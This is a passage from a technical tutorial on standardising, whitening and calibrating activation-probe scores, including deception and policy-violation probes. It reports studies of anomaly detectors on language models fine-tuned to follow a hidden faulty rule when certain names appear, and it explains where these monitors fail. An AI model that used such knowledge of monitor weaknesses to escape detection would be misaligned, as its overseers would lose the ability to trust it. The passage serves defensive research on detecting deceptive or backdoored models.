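How common such tails are depends on the model and the layer. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, projected activations from ESM3, a protein model, onto 5,000 random directions. The largest of 100,000 samples from a bell curve is typically about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, but at one middle layer of ESM3 the largest value was typically 8.0 standard deviations above it. Most of the layers they studied, across language, vision and biology models, were close to a bell curve in this respect. They also found that the kurtosis of the individual activation coordinates closely predicted the kurtosis of the random projections. Kurtosis measures tail weight and equals 3 for a bell curve, so computing it for each coordinate is a check for heavy tails that takes little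 computation.

Heavy tails can also occur in language models. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports kurtosis above 30 for some coordinates in Qwen2.5, particularly in the attention projections. The mixture above has a kurtosis of about 20. But many probes read the activations between layers instead, and a trained probe direction may behave differently from a single coordinate or a random direction. Developers therefore need to check the probe's own scores.

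Replacing the mean and standard deviation with the median and a rescaled interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) limits the influence of extreme values. In the example, this brings the FPR at 1.645 back to about 5.8% but raises the FPR at 3 to 1.4%, because the threshold moves down while the extreme negatives remain. *Privacy-Preserving Speaker Recognition with Cohort Score Normalisation* (2019) notes that reference scores rarely follow a bell curve, and that practitioners often standardise on only the highest of them. None of these methods guarantees a particular FPR. *Identities, Not Pairs* (2026) makes this point for face and speaker verification, and gets a guarantee by adding a separate calibration step after normalisation. For concept probes, developers can set the threshold at a percentile of the scores on held-out negatives, which avoids assuming a shape for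 the distribution.

### Standardising over concepts instead of texts

A similar formula can answer a different question if the reference scores come from other concepts. Nizan, Shrout and Tal (2025), in *Concept Retrieval*, take an image, such as an astronaut in space, and look for other images that share one of its concepts, such as "sunset" or "exploration journey". To measure how relevant a concept is to the image, they start with the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, which are vectors that represent the image and the concept. They found raw similarity too general, so they convert it:

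relevance = Φ((similarity − μ) / σ)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the similarities between this image and the concepts extracted from the whole dataset, or from a random subset of it. If those similarities are normally distributed, a relevance of 0.95 means the concept is closer to the image than 95% of the other concepts are.

This normalises the scores for each image, whereas standardising on negatives normalises them for each concept. If the embedding for "outdoors" is fairly similar to nearly every photograph, the concept could get a high relevance for many images, because each calculation compares it only with other concepts. Standardising over images would remove that advantage. Speaker-recognition researchers use both kinds of normalisation, T-norm for each test recording and Z-norm for each enrolled speaker, and sometimes average the two.

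Passing a score through Φ puts it between 0 and 1, but doesn't turn it into the probability that the concept is present. A standardised score of 1.645 becomes 0.95 for both probe A and probe C, but with a base rate of 50%, the probability of the concept is 61% for A and 76% for C.

### Strength or position between two prompts

It is easy to read a score on an anchor scale as a measure of strength, because 80 out of 100 sounds high. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) uses an anchor scale to measure personality. Its method, Persona-Vector Neutral Interpolation, scores a model from 0 to 100 on each of the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and neuroticism.

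For each trait, the model answers questions under a prompt that promotes the trait, one that discourages it and a neutral one. A second language model judges the first two sets of answers from 0 to 100, which gives average scores s₊ and s₋. It doesn't judge the neutral answers. Ma and colleagues instead average the activations over each set of answers, giving h₊, h₋ and h₀ for the neutral set, and calculate how far the neutral average lies along the line from h₋ to h₊:

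c = (h₀ − h₋)·(h₊ − h₋) / ‖h₊ − h₋‖²

They limit c to the range from 0 to 1, then place the neutral score at the same fraction of the distance between the judged scores:

trait score = s₋ + c (s₊ − s₋)

If the judged scores are 10 and 90 and c is 0.4, the model scores 42. The neutral point is therefore measured, while the prompts and the judge determine the two ends of the scale.

The gain was in stability. When Ma and colleagues repeated each measurement with ten sets of reworded prompts, their method had the smallest standard deviation for every trait and model. For extraversion in Qwen-2.5-7B, it was 2.5 points, compared with 15.3 when the judge scored open-ended answers directly and 10.5 and 12.8 on two standard questionnaires. For agreeableness in Qwen, however, the improvement over direct judging was only from 0.69 to 0.68.

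Stability doesn't show that the level is right, since a method that always returned 50 would be perfectly stable. The methods gave widely different levels. For neuroticism in Llama-3-8B, the new method gave 32, direct judging 12, and the questionnaires 31 and 43. Ma and colleagues claim lower variance and acknowledge that the absolute values can reflect the judge's preferences.

In principle, the judge makes the scale more than a position between two prompts. If judged scores rise linearly with the projection, choosing a more forceful prompt raises h₊ and s₊ together and leaves the neutral score unchanged. This can fail near the top of the judge's scale. Suppose the low anchor has a projection of 0 and a judged score of 5, and the neutral answers have a projection of 5. A promoting prompt with a projection of 10 and a judged score of 95 gives a neutral score of 50. A more forceful prompt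 with a projection of 20 might also get 95, since there is little room above it, and the neutral score would fall to 27.5 although the neutral answers had not changed.

The calculation also ignores how far the neutral answers are from the line. They could differ from both prompted sets in some other way and still get a c of 0.4. Ma and colleagues recognise that the neutral condition may not lie on the line and that limiting c to between 0 and 1 doesn't solve this.

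Without a judge or some other outside measure of strength, an anchor scale gives only a score's position relative to the anchors, so the number can mean little by itself. For example, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* rescales its environmental, social and governance scores for display so that the lowest and highest sentences in each test set score −1 and 1. Zero is the midpoint of the observed range, so a single extreme sentence can move it. The thresholds that best separated positives from negatives on separate validation data were 0.191, 0.397 and 0.385 on these scales.

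The length of a concept vector doesn't provide the missing unit of strength either. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) compared vectors for 171 emotions in a Gemma model. The longest included "playful", "kind" and "hysterical", and the shortest included "troubled" and "distressed". Length correlated at 0.41 with how positive the emotion was and only 0.24 with how far it was from average arousal, and the paper advises against reading length as intensity.

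The evidence that scores can track the amount of one concept is better. In the test with artificial ten-sentence paragraphs, *Measuring Concept Content* found rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.93 between the number of sentences on the concept and the score of a probe that averaged activations over tokens. For scores based on five concept vectors, the correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.83, and from 0.15 to 0.79 without the paragraphs that were entirely on or off the concept. A rank correlation shows that more of the concept tends to give a higher score, but not that equal steps in the score are equal steps in amount. The test also measures amount by counting sentences, so a paragraph with one alarming sentence about pollution counts as having less of the concept than one with five bland sentences about recycling.

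## Mahalanobis scoring

Mahalanobis scoring accounts for how activations vary in every direction at once, so it can change a probe's direction as well as its scale. Standardising only adjusts the scores after the developer has chosen a direction. The term "Mahalanobis scoring" covers two different scores. One measures how far an activation lies from a single set of examples, and so how unusual it is. The other compares the activation's distances from the negative and positive examples to show which class it resembles. If certain assumptions hold, this comparison gives a log-likelihood ratio, and equal scores are then equally strong evidence for every concept.

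### Covariance and whitening

The covariance of coordinates i and j is the average of

(hᵢ − μᵢ)(hⱼ − μⱼ)

over a set of activations with mean μ. It is positive if the two coordinates tend to be high together, and a coordinate's covariance with itself is its variance. The covariance matrix Σ holds the values for every pair. Dividing a covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1.

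Take two coordinates with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The activations form a long, thin cloud around the diagonal on which the coordinates are equal, with a standard deviation of 1.34 along the diagonal and 0.45 across it. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both 1.41 from the centre by ordinary distance. But (1, 1) lies along the cloud and is unremarkable, while (1, −1) is well outside it. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

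D(h, μ) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The two distances become 1.05 and 3.16. With a single coordinate, the formula reduces to |x − m| / s, the absolute value of the standardised score.

Whitening gives the same result in two steps. We rotate the activations so that the cloud's principal axes line up with the coordinate axes, then divide each new coordinate by its standard deviation. The cloud then has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so ordinary distance from its centre equals Mahalanobis distance.

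### Distance from one cloud

A developer who has only negative examples of a concept can score each activation by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean of those examples. If the negatives are normally distributed in k coordinates, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with a mean of k and a standard deviation of √(2k). A given distance is then equally unusual among the negatives of every concept.

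This distance has no sign, so an unusually honest text can score as high as an unusually deceptive one. A text in an unfamiliar language can also score that high. If a developer uses the same ordinary text as the reference for deception and for sycophancy, each text gets the same score for both concepts.

The distance also adds up variation from every coordinate, which can make a concept hard to detect. Suppose deception shifts activations by 4 standard deviations along one direction in a space of 1,000 coordinates. A probe along that direction has an AUROC of 99.8%. The squared distance from the negatives averages 1,000 for negatives and 1,016 for positives, with a standard deviation of about 45 in both classes. Scoring by this distance therefore gives an AUROC of only about 60%.

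Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested such distances on models with a known fault. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. They then calculated the mean and covariance of the activations on easy questions with names from the first group, and tested whether the detector could pick out the faulty-rule prompts among harder questions with names not used to fit it.

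Averaged over tasks, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. Local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around an activation with the density around its neighbours, did slightly better at 0.846 and 0.762. Results varied widely between tasks. For Llama on addition, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.925 across layers and reached 1.000 at the best layer. On questions about sentiment and city populations, the average AUROC over all the detectors was 0.53 and 0.49, even though Llama had learned the faulty behaviour. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector worked for every model and task.

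Their experiments also show how an unsigned distance can respond to the wrong difference. An earlier version of the datasets used only two names, Alice for normal prompts and Bob for faulty ones. When Johnston and colleagues introduced more names, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral fell on many tasks, often by a lot, and rose on only one. The detector had probably been responding to unfamiliar names as well as unfamiliar reasoning. In a science dataset, the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. Nearly every test prompt was therefore unusual, whichever rule the model followed, and the detectors on Mistral had an average AUROC of 0.52. A similar imbalance in the population dataset did less harm, and the average on the same model was 0.91.

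Rachmil, Betser and colleagues (2025) used distance from one cloud to detect violations of a written policy. They whitened activations using examples that complied with the policy, then used the length of the whitened activation as the score. According to Paper Notes' summary of *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, the method reached an F1 of 86.0% on DynaBench, a benchmark of conversations paired with policies. F1 is the harmonic mean of the TPR and the share of alarms that are correct. The detector needed no training and scored 9.1 points higher than fine-tuned detectors and 16 points higher than a language model acting as a judge.

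Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, give two reasons for caution. A word-count classifier that never saw the policy reached an F1 of 88% when they trained and tested it on different parts of DynaBench's test set. The same kind of classifier scored only 51 to 61% after training on DynaBench's training set. So many of the test labels can be predicted from the conversations' wording alone, but this doesn't show that the whitening detector relied on that wording.

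Their other test was harder to pass by spotting suspicious wording. They wrote 200 pairs of rules and crossed each with a pair of scenarios, so that every rule and every scenario appeared equally often with a violation and without one. For example, one rule lets a bank apply lighter checks to dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. Applying them to a dormant account holding $2,500 breaks the rule if the account is retail but not if it is institutional, and swapping the two limits reverses both answers. The whitening detector, with its original policy categories and no new examples, had an AUROC of 0.498. Most of the other fast detectors also scored close to chance, so the failure was not specific to whitening. It is still consistent with what the score measures, since a violation of one rule need not be far from the compliant examples of another.

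Distance from familiar examples can still be a useful warning that a probe's score may be unreliable. The Gaussian process probes in the next section serve the same purpose.

### Comparing distances from two means

With positives as well as negatives, we can ask how much more probable an activation is in one class than in the other. Suppose that both classes are normally distributed, with means μ₀ for negatives and μ₁ for positives and the same covariance matrix Σ. The probability density of an activation h in class c is

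p_c(h) = C exp(−½ D_c²)

where D_c is the Mahalanobis distance from h to μ_c. The constant C depends only on Σ and the number of coordinates, so it is the same for both classes and disappears from the ratio:

log (p₁(h) / p₀(h)) = ½ (D₀² − D₁²)

Half the difference between the squared distances is therefore the log-likelihood ratio. It is positive for an activation that lies nearer to the positives. To see that it is also a linear probe, expand the squared distance:

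D_c² = hᵀΣ⁻¹h − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term doesn't involve the class means, so it cancels in the difference. The rest is linear in h:

log-likelihood ratio = w·(h − ½(μ₀ + μ₁)), where w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

The term that cancels contains most of the variation that made deception hard to detect in the example with 1,000 coordinates. An activation can be far from both classes without being closer to one than the other.

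Statisticians call w Fisher's linear discriminant. No other linear probe has a larger separation, which equals the Mahalanobis distance between the two means:

d = √((μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀))

If Σ is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, w is the difference in means. So a difference-in-means probe with a threshold at the midpoint is the special case in which all coordinates are uncorrelated and have the same variance.

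The two-mean score needs no further standardising. For every concept, a score of 2 means that the activation is e² (about 7.4) times as probable among positives as among negatives.

Equal evidence still doesn't mean equal false-positive rates. As with an ideal logistic probe, the scores spread out more when the separation is larger. At a threshold of 2, a concept with a separation of 4 has an FPR of 0.6% and a TPR of 93%, while a concept with a separation of 2 has rates of 2.3% and 50%.

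### How correlation helps a probe

The two coordinates with a correlation of 0.8 show why whitening can improve a probe's ranking. Suppose the negatives have a mean of (0, 0) and the positives a mean of (1, 0). The difference-in-means probe ignores the second coordinate because its mean is the same in both classes. That probe has a separation of 1 and an AUROC of 76%.

The whitened direction is

w = Σ⁻¹(1, 0) = (2.78, −2.22)

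We can picture both coordinates as rising with formality, and only the first as also rising with deception. When the second coordinate is high, formality probably explains part of the first, so the probe subtracts that part. This raises the separation to 1.67 and the AUROC to 88%. At an FPR of 5%, the TPR rises from 26% to 51%.

The three activations below all have a difference-in-means score of 1.

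| Activation | Distance from negatives | Distance from positives | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 3.16 | 1.67 | 3.61 |
| (1, 0) | 1.67 | 0 | 1.39 |
| (1, 1) | 1.05 | 1.67 | −0.83 |

The activation (1, −1) is the most unusual of the three among negatives and is 37 times more probable among positives than among negatives. The activation (1, 1) is 2.3 times more probable among negatives, because formality accounts for its high first coordinate.

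### Estimating the covariance

We know Σ exactly in this example, but a developer has to estimate it. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, Σ contains about 8.4 million different variances and covariances. With 1,000 examples, the estimated matrix has zero variance in at least 3,098 directions, because the examples' deviations from their class means span at most 998. The estimated matrix therefore has no inverse, so the formula for w doesn't work.

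The estimate can be poor even when there are more examples than coordinates. The table assumes 1,000 normally distributed examples, half of them positives, and a true separation of 3 for the best probe. The figures come from standard large-sample approximations.

| Coordinates | Separation on the examples used for fitting | Separation on new examples | Factor by which the score overstates the log-likelihood ratio |
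|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 500 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| 900 | 11 | 0.8 | 140 |

With 500 coordinates, a score of 10 should be only about 2. The probe appears better than it is, ranks new examples worse than it could, and gives scores that are too extreme for the evidence. How extreme they are also depends on the number of examples, so scores for a concept with few examples are not comparable with scores for a concept with many.

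One remedy is to project the activations onto fewer directions first. Johnston and colleagues did this before calculating likelihoods, because they had fewer examples than coordinates. Another is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

Σ_λ = (1 − λ) Σ + λ v I

Here v is the average variance of the coordinates and λ lies between 0 and 1. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses λ from the data. At λ = 1, the direction is the difference in means again. In the two-coordinate example, λ = 0.5 gives a separation of 1.39, between the original 1 and the best possible 1.67. The score then understates the log-likelihood ratio by a factor of 1.6. Shrinkage usually helps when the estimate is noisy, but if λ differs between concepts, the distortion of the scale differs too.

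A diagonal covariance matrix is simpler because it keeps the variance of each coordinate and sets every covariance to zero, so a developer estimates only one number per coordinate. It would not help in the two-coordinate example, because both variances are 1 and the improvement comes entirely from the correlation.

Ignoring correlation also makes the probe count the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose that 100 coordinates each have a variance of 1, a difference of 1 between the class means, and a correlation of 0.8 with one another. The diagonal and full covariance matrices give the same direction, so the two probes rank examples identically. But the diagonal version treats the coordinates as 100 independent pieces of evidence, so its score overstates the log-likelihood ratio by a factor of about 80.

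Diagonal scaling can nevertheless rescue a probe when a few coordinates vary far more than the rest. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models. For each concept, they had a model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions under two opposed instructions, such as to be happy or to be sad. They took the difference between the mean activations and divided each coordinate by its average variance within the two sets of answers:

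vⱼ ∝ (mean of hⱼ in high set − mean of hⱼ in low set) / (½ (variance in high set + variance in low set))

They divide by the variance, not the standard deviation, for the same reason that w contains Σ⁻¹. Whitening divides a coordinate, and therefore the difference between its means, by its standard deviation. That scaled difference is the weight on the whitened coordinate, so applying it divides by the standard deviation a second time.

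This step was necessary for Google's Gemma 3 models, in which a single coordinate accounts for a large share of the variance. Without it, the separation between the two sides of a concept collapsed or changed sign over ranges of layers. The step was also necessary for the interest probe for Qwen 2.5. With the division, Martorell and Bianchi found separations of 1.54 to 6.29 on 40 short texts per concept that they did not use to build the probes. These figures are somewhat inflated because they chose the best layer using the same texts.

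A single high-variance coordinate can dominate a difference-in-means vector. Suppose that 16 coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1 and a true difference of 1 between the classes, while another has a standard deviation of 100 and no true difference. With 20 examples in each class, the sample means of the high-variance coordinate will typically differ by about 32 by chance, so the difference-in-means vector points almost entirely along it. On new texts the separation is close to zero, although the 16 useful coordinates could provide a separation of 4. In a small test set, chance differences in the high-variance coordinate can make the measured separation positive or negative. Dividing each coordinate's mean difference by its variance reduces the high-variance coordinate's weight from 32 to 0.003 and restores nearly all of the separation.

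The text used to estimate the covariance also matters. If the two coordinates had a correlation of −0.8 in that text but 0.8 in the text that the developer monitors, the probe would add the second coordinate when it should subtract it. The separation would be 0.59, compared with 1 without whitening.

A less obvious mistake is to estimate the covariance on positives and negatives together without first subtracting each class's own mean. With equal numbers of each, the total covariance is

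Σ_total = Σ + ¼ (μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ

The extra term is the variation that the concept causes. Using Σ_total instead of Σ keeps the direction of w but divides its length by 1 + d²/4. This does not change the ranking, so the error does not show up in AUROC. But the score is a fifth of the true log-likelihood ratio for a concept with separation d = 4, and half of it for one with d = 2.

### When the classes are not matching bell curves

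The derivation also assumes that both classes have the same covariance. If they don't, the log-likelihood ratio for normal classes is

½ (D₀² − D₁²) + ½ log(|Σ₀| / |Σ₁|)

where each distance uses the covariance matrix of its own class, and the determinant |Σ| grows with the volume of the cloud. The quadratic terms no longer cancel, so no linear probe can give the right answer everywhere.

Suppose the raw scores of negatives have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while those of positives have mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The linear formula, using the average of the two variances, makes a score of 3 about 6 times more probable among positives than among negatives, but it is actually 45 times more probable. The formula makes a score of −4 over 700 times more probable among negatives, but it is actually 3 times more probable among positives, because their scores are more spread out.

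Sadhu and colleagues found that the assumption of equal variances failed for their compliance probe, which is one reason they used AUROC as their main measure. Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class avoids the assumption but requires more data. Johnston and colleagues similarly compared a normal distribution fitted to trusted examples with one fitted to the unlabelled test examples. On Mistral, this method had an average AUROC of 0.828, against 0.816 for the plain Mahalanobis distance.

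Heavy tails are most damaging at high scores, where the linear formula implies very strong evidence. Take a concept with a separation of 4 and a text that scores 8 standard deviations above the average negative. According to the formula, this score is 26 billion times as probable among positives as among negatives. Suppose, however, that 1% of each class consists of oddly formatted texts, whose scores have the same mean as the rest of their class but a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1. Nearly all the negatives and most of the positives that score this high are then oddly formatted, and the score is really only about 3 times as probable among positives. The oddly formatted texts would barely change the AUROC.

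### How much whitening improves ranking

Sadhu and colleagues compared several ways of building a probe on the same activations. Their data covered 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, including EU data-protection law and US health-privacy law. For each area, they built a direction from examples that followed or broke the rules, using the last-token activations of Llama-3.2-1B. The difference-in-means probe had an average AUROC of 0.952. Whitening and shrinkage produced a statistically significant gain in at most one of the 20 areas, and shrinkage did very badly with only two pairs of examples. Logistic regression matched or slightly beat the difference in means at every sample size, with an average gain of only 0.003 at ten pairs.

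There was little room for improvement. A small neural network trained on the same activations reached 0.966, which in the normal-score model means a separation of 2.6 instead of 2.4. A word-counting classifier scored 0.896, so much of the task may have been too easy to show what whitening can add. The covariance was also hard to estimate, because the model's activations have 2,048 coordinates and the training sets contained only about 60 to 400 texts. With test sets of 16 to 100 pairs, a small improvement would not have been statistically significant in a single area.

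These results make full whitening hard to recommend as a routine way to improve ranking. Martorell and Bianchi's results are a good reason to check first for coordinates with very large variances, since dividing by those variances requires few examples and can turn a useless probe into a working one. Neither study tested whether whitened scores were accurate log-likelihood ratios, but Sadhu and colleagues found that thresholds transferred less well than directions between areas of regulation.

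### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

Covariance can also help to compare two probes. A developer might want to know whether a probe trained on one kind of dishonesty will work on another, and often starts with the cosine between the two directions. Ordinary cosine treats every direction in activation space as equally important, even those in which activations hardly vary. Mahalanobis cosine similarity weights the directions by the covariance of the target data:

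MCS(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv))

The numerator is the covariance between the scores of probes u and v, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. In the two-coordinate cloud, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 0, but their scores have a correlation of 0.8.

The formula contains Σ, while Mahalanobis distance contains Σ⁻¹, because whitening changes probes and activations in opposite ways. Whitening divides activations by their standard deviation in each direction, so the probe's weights must be multiplied by that standard deviation to keep the score the same.

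Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested how well this measure predicts a probe's AUROC on a new dataset. They used ten datasets on truthfulness (including role-play and insider trading), six on classifying gender, and eight standard language-processing benchmarks. For each pair of datasets within a group, they trained a logistic probe on the source dataset and split the target dataset in half. They used one half to compute the covariance and train a reference probe on the target task, and the other half to measure the source probe's AUROC.

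The table shows R², the share of the variation in AUROC that a straight-line fit accounts for.

| Model and datasets | Mahalanobis cosine | Ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, language benchmarks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 |

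R² was also at least 0.96 at three other layers of the 70B model. With a diagonal covariance matrix, which ignores correlations between coordinates, R² fell from 0.980 to 0.438 on the truthfulness data and from 0.936 to 0.002 on the language benchmarks. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage gave almost the same results as the full matrix.

Ying and colleagues also derived why the relation is nearly a straight line. Let s be the source probe's separation on the target data, and z the largest separation that any linear probe could achieve there. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, and Fisher's discriminant as the reference probe,

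MCS = (s / z) √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

When z is large, this is close to s / √(4 + s²). That expression rises steeply around zero and flattens towards 1, much like the formula for AUROC, Φ(s / √2). Plotting one against the other cancels most of the curvature, which leaves

AUROC ≈ 0.5 + 0.56 × MCS

For a separation of 1, the similarity is 0.45 and the line predicts an AUROC of 75%, while the exact value is 76%. For a separation of 2, the line predicts 90% and the exact value is 92%. The line can't be accurate for similarities close to 1, since it would give an impossible AUROC of 106% at a similarity of 1.

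The expression s / √(4 + s²) is also the correlation between the source probe's scores and the labels, with labels written as 0 and 1. A reference probe that separates the target examples almost perfectly acts as a substitute for their labels, so we would expect agreement with it to predict good ranking.

Ying and colleagues found four cases in which the straight line fits poorly:

| Change | R² |
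|---|---|
| Covariance within classes instead of total covariance | 0.83 |
| Difference in means as the reference probe | 0.79 |
| Simulated tasks with a largest separation between 0.1 and 2 | 0.67 |
| Simulated tasks with between 0.4% and 50% positives | 0.84 |

When computed with the within-class covariance, the similarity equals s / z, the probe's separation divided by the largest possible separation, so it doesn't flatten at high separations as AUROC does. When the largest possible separation is small, the relation between similarity and AUROC is close to a line for each task, but the slope differs between tasks. The best probe always has a similarity of 1, but its AUROC is 76% if the largest separation is 1 and 99.8% if it is 4. Many concept probes use a difference-in-means direction, which can be far from the best direction when used as the reference.

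Class imbalance is a particular concern for monitoring, where positives are rare. If z is large, a probe with a separation of 2 has a similarity of 0.71 on balanced data and 0.20 when 1% of the examples are positives, although its AUROC is 92% in both cases.

On the real datasets, z was always above 20, and on the main truthfulness data it ranged from 88 to 478. Much of this apparent separation probably comes from overfitting, because Ying and colleagues calculated z on the same half of the data they used to estimate the covariance. One dataset had only 371 examples in total, for activations with 8,192 coordinates. The fit to AUROC is more trustworthy because they measured AUROC on the other half.

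The method requires labelled examples from the target dataset to train the reference probe. A developer who has those labels can measure the source probe's AUROC directly, so Mahalanobis cosine similarity is more useful for explaining why a probe transfers than for replacing that measurement. Ying and colleagues suggest that a reference probe trained without labels might remove this requirement, but they did not try it.

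The similarity also cannot help us set a threshold because, like AUROC, it stays the same if we shift a probe's scores or multiply them by a positive number.

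## Turning scores into probabilities

If a deception probe and a sycophancy probe both returned correct probabilities, a developer could use one decision rule for both. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed case, an alarm is worthwhile only when the probability exceeds 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, for either concept. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* that after calibrating a classifier once, a developer can change this rule whenever the relative harm of the two errors changes, without refitting anything.

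A calibration map is a function, fitted on labelled examples, that turns raw scores into probabilities. Each concept needs its own map, fitted on examples that the probe did not train on. A logistic probe often separates its training examples perfectly, so a map fitted to them would turn almost every score into a probability near 0 or 1. When labelled examples are scarce, the developer can split them into three parts, train the probe on two and fit the map to its scores on the third. Repeating this with a different part held out each time gives three probes, each with its own map, and a new input gets the average of their probabilities.

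### Platt scaling

Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with the raw score x as its only input:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b))

The slope a sets how quickly the probability rises with the score, and the offset b sets where it crosses 50%. The usual fit minimises the log loss, the average of −log(probability given to the correct label).

This formula is exactly right if the scores of positives and negatives follow bell curves of equal width, because the log-likelihood ratio is then a straight line in x. For probes A, B and C from the earlier examples, with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the correct maps are:

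| Probe | Slope a | Offset b | Probability at a raw score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (separation 3) | 3 | −4.5 | 99% |
| B (separation 3, different scale) | 1.5 | −7.5 | 5% |
| C (separation 1) | 1 | −0.5 | 92% |

The maps absorb the differences in centre and spread, as standardising does, but they also take account of the separation.

Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, so it needs few examples to give a usable curve, but it needs more to be accurate at high scores. For example, a raw score of 3 from probe A has a true likelihood ratio of 90. Under the standard large-sample approximation, a map fitted on 50 positives and 50 negatives will typically estimate this ratio at between 29 and 280. With 500 of each, the range is 63 to 129.

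Platt scaling can also worsen calibration when its input is already a probability. If a probe's outputs are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, no choice of a and b makes the formula return its input unchanged, and the best fit turns a correct 1% into 7% and a correct 99% into 93%. Silva Filho and colleagues warn of this problem and of a similar one with overconfident classifiers, whose outputs need a curve that bends the opposite way from a sigmoid. For a logistic probe, the simple solution is to apply Platt scaling to the score before the sigmoid, where a = 1 and b = 0 leave the probability unchanged.

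### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression drops the assumption about bell curves and assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. Among all non-decreasing functions, it finds the one with the smallest average squared difference from the labels in the calibration set. The algorithm, called pool adjacent violators, is short:

1. Sort the examples by score and write each label as 0 or 1.
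2. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, replace both with their average.
3. Repeat, averaging over whole blocks, until the values never decrease.

For eight examples with the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, the third value is higher than the fourth, so both become their average, ½. The fifth value, 0, is still lower than ½, so the third, fourth and fifth values all become ⅓. The result is 0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1, 1.

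This example also shows the method's main weakness. The top three scores get a probability of 100% based on only three examples. In general, every score above the highest-scoring negative in the calibration set gets 100%. For probe A with 50 negatives, the highest one typically scores about 2.25, and 77% of positives score above that. The correct probability at 2.25 is only 90% when the classes are equally common. With 5,000 negatives, the score above which the method assigns 100% rises to about 3.7, where that probability is nearly correct.

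Practitioners often clip the output of isotonic regression, replacing 0 and 1 with values such as 0.001 and 0.999. These limits are guesses, and they set the probabilities for the very scores that raise alarms. Isotonic regression also gives the same probability to every score in a block, so it discards some of the probe's ranking. With thousands of labelled examples for each concept, these problems are small, and the method can fit curves that Platt scaling can't.

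### Beta calibration

Beta calibration lies between the two. It takes a score s between 0 and 1 and has three parameters:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + a ln s − b ln(1 − s)))

The formula follows from assuming that the scores in each class have a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and can be skewed towards either end. If a and b are equal, the formula is the same as Platt scaling applied to the log odds of s. If a = b = 1 and c = 0, it returns s unchanged, so scores that are already well calibrated can stay as they are.

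Unequal values of a and b let the map correct low and high scores differently. With a = 0.5, b = 1 and c = 0, a score of 99% stays at 99%, but a score of 1% becomes 9%. That would suit a probe whose high scores are reliable but whose low scores are too low.

With its third parameter, the formula needs somewhat more data than Platt scaling, but far less than isotonic regression. A developer first has to rescale a projection or a cosine to the range from 0 to 1. The parameters a and b must not be negative, because a negative value could reverse the ranking. Rounding can produce scores of exactly 0 or 1, which make the logarithms infinite. Three parameters are also too few to fit every increasing relation, which isotonic regression can do.

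### Calibration and ranking

A strictly increasing map preserves the order of scores, so it doesn't change AUROC. Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly because it creates ties.

Calibration therefore can't repair a probe that ranks badly, although it will show how weak the probe's evidence is. Suppose each concept occurs in 1% of inputs, and both A and C are perfectly calibrated. The probability that the concept is present then reaches 50% only when the score's likelihood ratio is at least 99. For A this takes a raw score of 3.03, which 49% of positives exceed, while for C it takes a raw score of 5.1, which only about one positive in 50,000 exceeds.

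Calibrating each concept with its own map changes how scores rank across concepts, but not within each concept. If a reviewer reads the highest scores from all concepts in a single list, some concepts' alarms move up the list and others move down.

### Correcting for the base rate

A calibration map learns the base rate of its calibration set along with everything else. If the inputs being monitored have a different base rate, the developer can correct the log odds:

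corrected log odds = calibrated log odds − log odds of old base rate + log odds of new base rate

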